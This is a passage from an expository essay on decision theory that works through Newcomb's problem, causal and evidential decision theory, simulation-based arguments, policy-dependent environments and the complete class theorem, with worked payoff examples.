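With the 99 per cent predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. It seems odd to call a theory of choice rational when its followers know in advance that they will average far less. *Timeless Decision Theory* imagines evidential decision theorists "taking Caribbean vacations" while causal decision theorists struggle for tenure.

Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box. The economist William Bamberger, one of the letter writers, objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups when they should compare the options open to one person. Spencer and Wells make the same point in terms of rooms. One-boxers almost always choose in a room that contains more than $1 million, and two-boxers in a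 room that contains $1,000, so one-boxers can choose badly and still leave with more money than two-boxers who choose well.

This reply will persuade those who already think that a choice deserves no credit for the situation in which it is made, though it has the merit of not dismissing every difference in wealth. Spencer and Wells describe a person who can press a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other nothing, and a predictor has tried to put the $100 behind the button that she won't press. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor correctly predicts 90 per cent of right-handed presses but only half of left-handed ones.

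Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, wherever the $100 is, so each left-handed press is causally dominated. But right-handers average $15 and left-handers average $50, although every room contains exactly $105. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand and that the principle of causal dominance is false.

They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but for a different reason. Someone who has decided to two-box can know that she is choosing the act that pays more in her actual situation, but someone who has decided to press the white button expects the money to be behind the black one, so she can't be guided in this way by what would pay most. This condition resembles ratifiability, which requires an act to look best to someone who has settled on it. Because their argument applies only when the agent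 can still know which act pays more after she has decided, they don't need to claim that causally dominated acts are always wrong.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) accepts that evidential decision theorists tend to end up far richer in Newcomb's problem but denies that this vindicates their theory, because their success doesn't generalise. It might not extend to the case of Fisher's gene, for example, if the gene has no influence on which decision theory people accept. Evidential decision theorists who quit smoking would then carry the gene at the usual rate of 30 per cent. With the payoffs used for the smoker, they would average 88.6, while causal decision theorists who continue smoking would average 93.4. However, an evidential decision theorist who knew this would no longer treat quitting as evidence that they lack the gene.

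### A narrower dominance principle

Kment also rejects causal dominance as a general principle, but the principle he replaces it with sometimes recommends one-boxing. He starts from a bet invented by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A woman is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether the past and the laws require her to keep it down.

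| | They require her to keep it down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, and she has no influence over the past or the laws. But she is certain to lose $1 if she raises her arm and to win $1 if she keeps it down. Kment and Ahmed agree that she should keep it down. Requiring the agent to regard every combination of act and state as possible would exclude this bet, but it would also exclude Newcomb cases in which the agent believes the predictor is infallible.

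Kment argues that we should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts our decision doesn't affect. His restricted dominance principle therefore adds a condition to causal independence. The probability of each state must stay the same when we assume that the first act is compatible with those facts, and also when we assume this of the second. The bet violates this condition because, if raising her arm is compatible with the past and the laws, they certainly don't require her to keep it down.

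In Newcomb's problem, the verdict depends on whether the person thinks that facts outside her influence determine her choice. If she is certain that they do, evidential decision theory gives the right answer and she should take one box. Restricted dominance applies if she is certain that they don't, and she should then take both. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average of its values under the two hypotheses, which strongly favours one-boxing. For example, if the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and either choice is equally likely given that outside facts determine it, she should take one box whenever her probability for determination is above about 0.2 per cent.

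Kment considers the objection that, on his theory, a small change in a person's beliefs can greatly change the values of her acts. Suppose she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that outside facts give one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 without guaranteeing it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that they guarantee it, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this happens because his theory evaluates each act on the assumption that it is possible, and under full determination only the act she will actually perform is possible. This explains the change, but it is still hard to see why the last 0.0001 of chance should matter so much to someone deciding about money.

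### Deliberation and the disappearing correlation

Ellery Eells tried to show that evidential decision theorists should take both boxes too. Suppose the person feels a tickle in her finger exactly when the opaque box is full. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Evidential decision theory then recommends two-boxing, because the acts differ only by the extra $1,000.

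There may be no such tickle, but Eells (1982) argued that a rational person has a substitute in the knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Whatever the predictor detected can lead her to one-box only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one-boxing look best. If T describes those beliefs and desires and she knows T, then

P(full | one box, T) = P(full | both boxes, T).

This also points to a weakness Nozick noticed in his example of the two possible fathers. The son already knows that he prefers academic life, and that preference seems as good a sign of the gene as the career would be.

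In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) objects that Eells did not explain where the beliefs and desires in T come from. Brian Skyrms had modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which a person becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. In his model, the gap between the two probabilities of a full box also shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

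Suppose she starts out undecided. The gap is large, so one-boxing looks better and she leans towards it. As she grows more confident, the gap shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts tie and she stops, almost certain to take one box but never fully decided. If she had started out nearly certain to take both boxes, she would have become fully certain of it. Eells's conclusion therefore depends on where she starts.

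Eells answered with a model in which the person feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger thinks this adds an attitude that isn't part of evidential decision theory. He instead lets the gap keep shrinking even when the acts tie. In his model, a person who starts by leaning towards one box begins to favour taking both once the gap falls below 0.001, and she always ends up certain that she will take both. In one version she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

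Huttegger's result holds only if the person expects the correlation to disappear entirely. If a gap of just over 0.001 remained, one-boxing would still be better. Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still disagree when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. For instance, the person might think that a last-minute impulse could override her decision and that the predictor may have detected her weakness for it. Her act would then be evidence about what is in the box even if she knew her own beliefs and desires.

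Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied the model to a problem without a dominant act. Tereza is in Damascus, and Death, who reliably predicts people's movements, will look for her tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Under evidential decision theory, applied without any deliberation, she should stay, because she will probably meet Death in either city and staying avoids the loss of 1. If she follows causal decision theory, each city looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. In some versions of the causal theory, deliberation settles on fleeing with a probability slightly below one half.

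Khan proved that in Newcomb's problem, exactly how the correlation disappears does not affect the final choice. In Tereza's problem it does, and under one plausible specification the model gives no definite answer. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that deliberation has removed the correlation, so that Death is in Aleppo with probability q whether she stays or flees. Staying is then worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so staying is better only if q is above 0.45. In Newcomb's problem, once the correlation is gone, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the probability that the box is full. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises the same objection to Eells, that removing the correlation yields the right act when that act is dominant but not in every problem.

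### An agent who may be the prediction

One can also argue that causal decision theorists should take only one box. A predictor might forecast the choice by simulating the person in detail. The simulated person would seem to see the same two boxes, so anyone facing the choice can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. She therefore can't rule out that her choice affects what the box contains.

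Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the predictor's simulation of that person. One-boxing gains $1 million if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is the real person. The expected gain is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, or $499,500, and any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation favours one-boxing. The calculation assumes that the simulated person cares how much money the real one receives.

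A less accurate predictor makes the probabilities controversial. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random, and after tails, it simulates the person and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. This predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. Some philosophers would have the person give heads and tails equal probability, which leaves a probability of 1/4 that she is the simulation. Others weight each outcome by the number of copies it produces, two for tails and one for heads, and arrive at 1/3. One-boxing has the higher causal expected payoff on both views, by $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

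Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends. Let p be the probability that the person one-boxes (takes only the opaque box), and let F(p) be the resulting probability that the predictor fills that box. For the coin-tossing predictor, F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The ex ante best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff, including the effect of p on the predictor. Here, that policy is to one-box for certain, with an expected payoff of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing for certain.

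If F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, a fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. One example is 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3. A predictor could produce it by running three simulations, then predicting the majority result with probability 5/6 and the opposite result otherwise. For any continuous F, a series of such models can approximate the predictor as closely as one likes. If F is also differentiable, the models can assign the person probabilities of being a simulation that reflect how F changes near her actual policy.

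In the polynomial and differentiable cases, they proved that causal decision theory permits every ex ante best policy if the agent divides her probability between being the real person and being one of the simulations by a generalised version of the copy-counting rule. The theory may also permit worse policies, so an agent who follows it can still end up with one.

The claim that the person should have these beliefs at all is less secure. A predictor could work from a DNA sample without running anything that resembles her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps still identify with the prediction, because she should treat anything certain to act exactly like her as a copy of herself. Many causal decision theorists would rather accept losing the million than accept this view.

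The mathematical results hold only if F is at least continuous and the copies' choices are statistically independent of one another once their policies are fixed. For some discontinuous functions, no reasonable assignment of probabilities makes causal decision theory agree with the ex ante best policy. Nozick's original predictor has a discontinuous F, because he leaves the opaque box empty for anyone he expects to choose at random. If he never errs, F(p) is 0 for every p below 1 and jumps to 1 when the person is certain to take one box.

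## Where the proof fails when the environment responds to the policy

Suppose the makers of a self-driving car test it by having it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which style it is using. The trial will probably favour careful driving, because the car has fewer accidents on careful days and loses only a little time. But if the makers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys will take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) uses this example to introduce environments in which the payoff depends on the agent's policy as well as its act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case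 Robustness* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, normally assumes that the environment does not vary with the policy.

The complete class theorem makes the same assumption, which enters its proof in steps 1, 2 and 5. Step 1 lists a rule's payoff in each state and assumes that every rule faces the same states. Step 2 assumes that tossing a coin between two rules gives the average of their payoffs. Step 5 finds a single set of weights and uses it as a prior for all the rules. Steps 3 and 4 place a hyperplane between two convex sets, which doesn't depend on what the points represent.

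### Weights that change with the policy

In Newcomb's problem, each policy can be written as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs, in thousands of dollars, in the states "full" and "empty". One-boxing is (1000, 0) and two-boxing is (1001, 1). Two-boxing pays 1 more in each state, so one-boxing is dominated and is not optimal under any prior. A policy that one-boxes with probability p is the point (1001 − p, 1 − p), which lies on the line between the other two points.

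The theorem is true of these points. They form a convex set, and its only admissible point, two-boxing, is optimal for every prior. But the points no longer tell us what each policy earns. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, mentions a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the predictor foresees p and fills the box with probability p. The policy then earns

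p(1001 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − p) = 1000p + (1 − p) = 1 + 999p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the dominated policy earns the most. The left-hand side is still a weighted sum of the policy's two coordinates, but the weights, p and 1 − p, depend on the policy. Step 5 uses the same weights for every policy, so it can't reproduce this calculation.

For a predictor that fills the box with probability F(p), the policy earns 1000F(p) + 1 − p. If F is differentiable, raising p by a small ε changes the payoff by about ε(1000F′(p) − 1), where F′(p) is the rate at which the probability of a full box rises with p. A state-by-state comparison holds the contents of the box fixed, so it includes the −1 but omits 1000F′(p). For Aaronson's predictor, F′(p) is always 1, so the omitted term is a thousand times larger than the included one.

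The predictor's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the omitted term. Neal notes that Aaronson's predictor can be right as little as half the time. This happens when p is 1/2, because the act and the prediction are then two separate fair coin tosses. A small increase in p still raises the probability of a full box by the same amount.

Nozick's predictor penalises randomising, so the payoff is 1 − p for every p below 1 and 1000 at p = 1. Neal finds this penalty unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms.

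With other discontinuous predictors there may be no best policy. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if p is strictly greater than 1/2. Every policy above 1/2 earns 1001 − p, so the agent always gains by moving closer to 1/2, but at 1/2 the box is empty. In a finite classical problem, there is a best rule for any prior. Bell and colleagues show that a best policy also exists in a policy-dependent environment if payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the policy. They expect such continuity to be common in practice. A predictor that can't work out an agent's exact probabilities can still estimate them by sampling the agent's choices, and the probability of each prediction then varies continuously with p.

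### Mixtures that do not earn the average

Bell and colleagues also give a version of Death in Damascus in which travelling costs nothing and Death knows the traveller's policy. If she stays in Damascus with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with probability p too, but his choice is a separate draw. She survives if she stays and he goes to Aleppo, which has probability p(1 − p), or if she flees and he goes to Damascus, which has the same probability. Survival is worth 10, so her policy earns

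10 × 2p(1 − p).

Always staying and always fleeing each earn 0. A fair coin toss between them earns 5, although step 2 implies that it should earn their average, 0. An agent with a fixed prior over states that don't depend on the policy never needs to randomise, but here the fair coin toss is the only best policy.

Step 2 fails because p enters the calculation twice, once through the traveller's act and once through Death's destination. In general, if an outcome depends on n separate draws from the same policy, the expected payoff is a polynomial of degree up to n in the policy's probabilities, but averaging works only when the degree is 1.

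The repeated draws can also come from a single forgetful agent. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) discusses a driver who will pass two motorway exits but can't remember at the second whether she has passed the first. She gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both. If she leaves with probability e at each exit, she earns 4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² on average. This is 0 if she always leaves, 1 if she never leaves, and 4/3 if she leaves with probability 1/3.

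Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use the fact that every polynomial in a policy's probabilities is the expected payoff of some problem with a forgetful agent. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all such problems efficiently as they grow. In a classical finite problem with a fixed prior, by contrast, a statistician can find the best policy by comparing the acts one by one after each observation.

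A little randomness can raise the expected payoff even in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the person and goes with the majority. If the person and each simulation two-box with a small probability ε, the majority two-boxes with a probability of about 3ε², which costs about 3ε² million dollars on average. Taking the second box with probability ε adds ε thousand dollars on average, which exceeds the cost when ε is small enough. The best ε is about 1/6000, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08. The gain is only eight cents, but it means that always one-boxing is no longer the best policy.

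A mixture can beat the average of two policies without being the best policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), the expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, where p is the probability of one-boxing. Two-boxing with certainty earns 1/4, and one-boxing with certainty earns 3/4. The even mixture earns 9/16, which is more than their average of 1/2, but one-boxing with certainty is the best policy.

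### Whole environments as states

A natural response to these problems is to choose states that the policy can't affect. Each state could be a whole environment, including how it responds to every possible policy. For example, in one state the predictor fills the box with probability p, and in another it ignores the person and tosses a coin. The person's policy affects what is in the box, but it needn't affect which kind of predictor she faces.

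This repairs steps 1 and 5. Each coordinate is now what a policy would earn in an environment once the environment has responded to it, and a prior over environments weights them the same way for every policy. One-boxing is no longer dominated, because it earns the most in the environment where the predictor fills the box with probability p.

Step 2 can still fail. In one example, an agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, and a predictor draws its prediction independently from the same policy. In environment 1, the reward is 1 if the act and the prediction are both A, and 0 otherwise. In environment 2, the reward is 1 if they are both B, and 0 otherwise. The policy's expected reward is therefore p² in environment 1 and (1 − p)² in environment 2.

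| Probability of A | Payoff in environment 1 | Payoff in environment 2 | Expected payoff if the environments are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising p always increases the first payoff and reduces the second, so no policy dominates another and every p is admissible. Now let w be the prior probability of environment 1. The expected payoff is

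wp² + (1 − w)(1 − p)².

Always choosing A earns w, and always choosing B earns 1 − w. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, then p² is less than p and (1 − p)² is less than 1 − p. The expected payoff is therefore less than wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), which is a weighted average of w and 1 − w. So for any w, at least one of the pure policies earns strictly more.

The policy p = 1/2 is therefore admissible but not optimal for any prior, so direction (b) of the theorem is false. The Bayes-optimal policies also don't form a complete class. The only ones are p = 0 and p = 1, and neither dominates p = 1/2, because each earns 0 in one environment while p = 1/2 earns 1/4 in both.

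The proof fails at step 4 because the set of available points from step 2 is not convex. These points form a curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that bends towards the origin and passes through (1/4, 1/4). Step 3 is correct, since no available point lies in Q, the region of points that would dominate (1/4, 1/4). But any line through (1/4, 1/4) that has Q on one side must have nonnegative weights, and at least one end of the curve then lies on the same side as Q, so no line separates Q from the available points.

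In the earlier example of three acts and two states, the cautious act was rejected because a coin toss between the other two did better in each state. Here a coin toss earns only (1/4, 1/4), half the average of the pure policies in each environment. An agent who wants the highest guaranteed payoff will still choose p = 1/2. No prior makes this choice optimal, but no other policy does better in both environments, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to change.

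#### When direction (b) still holds

Direction (b) can still hold when payoffs are curved. With finitely many environments, it holds if every mixture does at least as well as the corresponding average in every environment. The points at or below some available point then form a convex set, and steps 3 to 5 work with that set in place of S.

For example, suppose the traveller isn't sure whether Death reads her policy or always waits in Damascus. If she stays with probability p, she earns 20p(1 − p) in the first case and 10(1 − p) in the second. The admissible policies are those with p between 0 and 1/2, and each is optimal for some prior. If the two cases are equally likely, she should stay with probability 1/4.

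Separate draws hurt the agent in the example with acts A and B because it needs the act and the prediction to agree. They help the traveller because she needs to be where Death isn't. The curves therefore bend in opposite directions, and (b) fails only in the first example.

#### Why direction (a) survives

Direction (a) says that a policy is admissible if it is optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability. Its proof compares two weighted sums with the same weights and never mixes policies, so it remains valid when payoffs are curved, as long as the prior over environments doesn't change with the policy. With curved payoffs, however, an admissible policy may not maximise expected payoff under any prior.

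### Private and shared randomisation

The counterexample depends on the predictor making a separate draw. Suppose instead that the agent and the predictor see the same toss of a fair coin. After heads, the agent chooses A and the predictor predicts A. After tails, they do the same with B. The agent earns 1 in environment 1 after heads and 1 in environment 2 after tails. Its expected payoffs are (1/2, 1/2), which dominate (1/4, 1/4).

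A policy that follows a shared coin with probability t of heads earns (t, 1 − t). As t varies from 0 to 1, these points form the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The set is convex again, and every point on the segment is optimal when the two environments are equally likely. Policies that randomise privately are still available, but those with p strictly between 0 and 1 are no longer admissible.

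The same repair works for other environments. If a coin selects one of several policies and the environment responds to the policy selected, the expected payoff in each environment is the average of the policies' payoffs, as step 2 requires. However, the agent can't arrange this alone, because the predictor has to learn the result of the toss before making the prediction. A coin that the agent tosses in secret afterwards doesn't help.

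Sharing the coin makes the set convex, but a shared draw is often worse for the agent than a private one. The table below compares the two when the agent gives each option the same probability.

| Problem | Payoff with private or separate draws | Payoff with one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| The two environments | 1/4 in each | 1/2 in each |
| Death in Damascus | 5 | 0 |
| The forgetful driver | 5/4 | 1/2 |
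| Rock-paper-scissors against a player who can simulate the agent | 0 | −1 |

The driver's two columns match two kinds of policy that Fox and colleagues distinguish. A behavioural policy randomises separately at each decision, while a mixed policy randomises once at the outset and then follows a fixed plan. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so her only fixed plans are to leave at both or at neither, and a mixed policy never earns her more than 1. Fox and colleagues also describe a combination in which the first draw selects a behavioural policy, which then makes its own draws. A driver who can do this does no worse than with a behavioural policy alone, because she can still choose the one that earns 4/3.

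Separate draws can also leave a game without an equilibrium, which is a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Fox and colleagues give a version of matching pennies in which Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day of the game. He has forgotten what he submitted, and he loses if the two moves differ. If he draws the two moves separately, they will often differ, so he can't mix "always heads" with "always tails" without losing more often. The usual proof that an equilibrium exists requires each player's best responses to form a convex set, and Bob's don't. If he can randomise once at the outset, the set is convex and an equilibrium exists.

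The last row of the table comes from a setting in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024). Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to simulate it first. In one version she learns only the robot's probabilities, and in another she learns which action it will take. Suppose the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and Bob gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help Alice, so Bob earns 0 on average, but if she knows the action she wins every time.

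Bob could instead choose at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. His overall probabilities are the same as before, but now both kinds of simulation reveal the action. Alice effectively learns the result of any random choice made before the simulation, but not of one made inside the robot unless her simulation can predict it.

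Let σ(s) be the probability that the robot takes action s, and let u(r, s) be Bob's payoff when Alice responds with r. If Alice knows the action, Bob earns the sum of σ(s) u(r(s), s) over the actions, where r(s) is her best response to s. This is a weighted average of payoffs that don't depend on σ, so step 2 holds for mixtures. If she knows only the probabilities, her response r(σ) depends on σ as a whole. Bob then earns the sum of σ(s) u(r(σ), s), and changing σ can change the payoff in every term.

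### Predictors that guess the act

Most discussions of Newcomb's problem assume that the predictor guesses the act itself and is right with a fixed probability a, whichever act the person takes. In thousands of dollars, a policy that one-boxes with probability p then earns

p × 1000a + (1 − p)(1001 − 1000a).

This is a straight line in p, so a mixed policy earns the weighted average of what the two pure policies earn. Bell and colleagues note that this version can be represented by an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the act. That is enough here because, given the act the person took, the prediction doesn't depend on her policy. The model can treat one-boxing as a gamble that pays 1000 with probability a, and two-boxing as one that pays 1001 with probability 1 − a and 1 otherwise.

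All five steps of the proof then work with environments as states. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is either 0.99 or 0.5. One-boxing has expected payoffs (990, 500) and two-boxing has (11, 501), so neither dominates. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff overall whenever the probability that the accuracy is 0.99 exceeds 1/980. A causal decision theorist would reject these payoffs because the model treats a prediction made in advance as a result of the act.

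The predictor's fixed accuracy must hold for each act whatever the person's policy is, and a steady success rate across a population doesn't guarantee this. Neal imagines that half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, and predicts one-boxing only for the first, is right for 80 per cent of both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a person who knows she is in the first group can infer that her box is full. Two-boxing would earn her 1001, whereas the fixed-accuracy model gives it an expected payoff of 201.

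To be equally accurate about people who randomise, the predictor has to foresee how their coins will land, which is possible for some kinds of randomising. Neal mentions a person who decides to one-box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The choice is effectively random for her until she works out the sum, but a predictor who can simulate her thoughts could work it out first, so she and the predictor share the coin in the sense used above.

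If the predictor can foresee deliberate choices but not a coin toss, the toss can count as a separate act. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives the traveller in Damascus a fair coin that Death can't predict, and finds that evidential decision theory then recommends tossing it. With survival worth 10 and no penalty for travelling, tossing the coin is worth 5. An ordinary decision process with three acts can represent this problem.

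Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows the probabilities but not the act is the more realistic case for AI systems. A program's choices can be random for practical purposes, while someone who has its source code can still predict the probability of each choice.

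## Redescribing the states to restore independence

The mistake of the student who went out instead of studying was to use passing and failing as her states. The standard reply is to keep dominance reasoning but replace states that depend on the act with finer ones that specify how the outcome would depend on the act. The student has two acts, and each can lead to a pass or a fail, so there are four finer states. The probabilities below give her the same chances of passing as before, 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she goes out.

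| State | Probability | Payoff of studying | Payoff of going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She passes only if she goes out | 0 | −8 | 5 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Her choice tonight doesn't affect which row is true, because each row already covers both acts. Going out no longer dominates studying, since studying has a payoff 3 higher in the second row. A single set of probabilities now gives expected payoffs of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for going out. Jeffrey's formula gave the same figures using a different set of probabilities for each act.

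This construction works for any finite problem. Heckerman and Shachter point out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that a problem with *a* acts and *c* outcomes has at most *cᵃ* states to distinguish. Schipper (2016) calls the full set the canonical state space in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*.

Nobody can observe which of these states is actual. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, gives the example of a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can never find out how the same surgery would have gone at another. Similarly, a student who studies and passes learns that the actual state is in one of the first two rows, but not which. The probabilities 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08 would give her the same expected payoffs as those in the table, because they imply the same chance of passing for each act.

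### Counterfactuals, dependency hypotheses and response functions

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They call a claim of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen" a counterfactual. Their expected payoff for an act is

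U(a) = Σ P(if a were done, o would result) u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes.

The formula requires a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows how it can fail without one. Someone offers a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and have probability zero. The formula then values the bet at zero, the same as declining it, even though taking it guarantees a loss.

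The philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem in 1981 by averaging an act's payoff over *dependency hypotheses*, as Joyce's formula for causal decision theory does. Each hypothesis fully describes how the things the agent cares about depend, or don't depend, on her present act. It can give the chances of an act's possible outcomes instead of specifying one outcome. If each hypothesis specifies one outcome for each act, and outcomes include everything the agent cares about, Lewis's method agrees with Gibbard and Harper's formula. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory all relied on counterfactuals and differed mainly over how to interpret them and how determinate they are.

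When the environment responds to a policy, the table needs a column for each policy. A *response function* specifies the outcome the environment would give for each policy the agent might have. The supplier who packs 2 defective units for buyers who inspect and 5 for buyers who don't has one response function, which gives the buyer 47 for inspecting and 20 for not inspecting. Once he has packed the crate, however, the buyer's present act can't change its contents, so each dependency hypothesis assigns the same number of defective units to both acts.

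### Newcomb's problem described both ways

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box yields $1 million or nothing, and taking both yields $1,001,000 or $1,000. There are therefore four possible ways the money could depend on the choice.

| State | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full either way | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty either way | $0 | $1,000 |
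| It is full only if the person takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| It is full only if the person takes both boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 |

A causal decision theorist accepts only the first two rows because the choice can't affect what is already in the box. In those rows, two-boxing dominates. This holds even if the predictor is perfect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel held that someone who takes one box and wins $1 million would still have done better by taking both.

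The third row is the response function of a perfect predictor. If the person is certain she faces such a predictor, this is the only state. She then chooses between $1 million from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so one-boxing is better.

Both descriptions satisfy independence, since the choice doesn't affect which row is true in either. They lead to opposite recommendations because they contain different rows. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that each side accuses the other of making the student's mistake. Independence can't settle the dispute, because each side can draw up a table that satisfies it.

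With all four rows, neither act dominates. Suppose we exclude only the fourth and give the third a probability of m. One-boxing gains $999,000 in the third row and loses $1,000 in the first two, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever m is above 0.001. If the first three rows have probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. These are the evidential values for a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy, so someone can reach the evidential verdict with probabilities that don't vary with the act.

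We can't tell from the predictor's record which rows to include. Suppose that a thousand one-boxers all found $1 million and a thousand two-boxers all found an empty box. The third row may have been true for all of them, or the first row may have been true for the one-boxers and the second for the two-boxers. The record fits both explanations because no one made both choices with the same pair of boxes.

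*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) finds a similar ambiguity in the original story, which doesn't specify which of two games the person is playing. In one game, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given the choice. In the other, the person can't affect the prediction's probability and chooses independently of the prediction. With a perfect predictor, the choice can be independent of the prediction only if the person is certain to choose one particular act.

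The meaning of "if I took both boxes" may not favour one description. Stalnaker, who proposed the counterfactual formula before Gibbard and Harper published it, held that the prediction would be the same whichever act the person took. But Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that the probabilities of such counterfactuals equal evidential ones once we consider how the agent updates on her own act. After she takes both boxes, "if I took both boxes, the opaque one would be empty" is true exactly when that box is empty, so her probability for it is the probability of an empty box given two-boxing.

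### When every response function is a state

Including every row avoids having to choose between them. This makes the states independent of the policy in every problem, but the complete class theorem then excludes nothing.

Suppose there are n policies and two outcomes, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Each response function assigns one of the two outcomes to each policy, so there are 2ⁿ response functions. With three policies, there are eight states.

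| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only A gets a reward in state 4, so neither B nor C can dominate A. Likewise, only B gets a reward in state 6, and only C in state 7. However many policies there are, each has a state in which it alone gets a reward, so every policy is admissible.

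Every policy is also optimal for some prior, even if the prior must give each state positive probability. If state 4 has probability 0.93 and each of the others has 0.01, then A has an expected payoff of 0.96, while B and C have 0.04 each. If all eight states are equally likely, the three policies tie at 1/2.

Randomising doesn't help, even if the environment responds to whichever policy the draw selects, so that a mixture earns the average of its policies' rewards. Each state has an opposite in which exactly the other policies are rewarded. A mixture that does better than another in one state does worse by the same amount in the opposite state. So no mixture dominates another, and all of them are optimal when the states are equally likely. The theorem still holds, but its complete class contains every policy.

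Schipper shows that adding states can also excuse choices that seem to violate Savage's axioms. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on green, but on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". This violates the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in what the bets pay if the ball is blue, and within each choice both bets pay the same for blue.

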